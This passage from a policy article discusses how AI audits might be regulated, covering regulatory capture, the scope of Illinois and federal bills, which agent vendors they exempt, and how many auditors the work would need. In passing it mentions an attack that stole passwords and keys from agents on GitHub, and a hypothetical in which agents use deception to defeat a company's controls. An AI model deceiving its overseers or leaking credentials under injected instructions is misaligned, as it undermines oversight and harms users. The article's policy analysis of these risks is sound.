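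Finally, a regulator can come to serve the industry it supervises. Government evaluators who work inside an AI company would depend on its staff for help and might hope to work there later. A government that wants its country to lead in AI may also dislike findings that delay a release. The Institute for Security and Technology nevertheless argues that government assessments could be faster and more independent than a new private market. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors, partly because they don't want to rely entirely on the government's expertise and capacity.

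The government is probably the better choice for setting standards and checking auditors, even if private firms do most of the testing. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups urged the Senate to have the government set binding standards and require independent audits. They also wanted states to keep the right to pass stricter laws, which gives some protection against a captured federal regulator. None of the three major bills would override stricter state laws.

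### Agents that the laws don't reach

The Illinois law would not require Marlow to hire an auditor, because Marlow rents its model from a developer and earns far less than $500 million a year. Most companies that sell agents would also be exempt. A bigger business such as HubSpot, whose Breeze agent appears in the AI Agent Index, would be exempt unless it also trained a frontier model. The federal proposals also focus on frontier developers. The law firm McGuireWoods notes that the June draft's requirements would not apply to most companies that use AI models in their daily operations.

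OpenAI, Anthropic and Google both train models and sell agents, but their customers might still learn little about prompt injection from an audit under the Illinois law. The developer's framework has to address catastrophic risks, which the Act defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in one incident. The Comment and Control attack, which stole passwords and access keys from agents on GitHub, would ordinarily be far too small to count.

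Even the Hugging Face break-in might not have been reportable. Nobody died or was injured, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if its agents had used deception to defeat the company's controls in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

An audit of the model's developer can't replace an audit of Marlow's agent, because Marlow wrote the instructions and gave the agent access to the inbox and customer database. The SAFE AI Act could still affect Marlow indirectly. If developers were liable for what their models did inside other companies' products, the developer that rents Marlow its model might contractually require Marlow to get an outside audit, and would have its own reason to reject a lenient auditor.

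Extending the Illinois approach to every agent vendor would take far more auditors. If 5,000 vendors each needed two testers for three weeks, as Marlow did, the work would occupy about 650 people full time. A regulator could instead let vendors keep buying their own audits and commission a second audit of 100 agents chosen at random each year. That would take about 13 people, and every auditor would know that another auditor might repeat its work.
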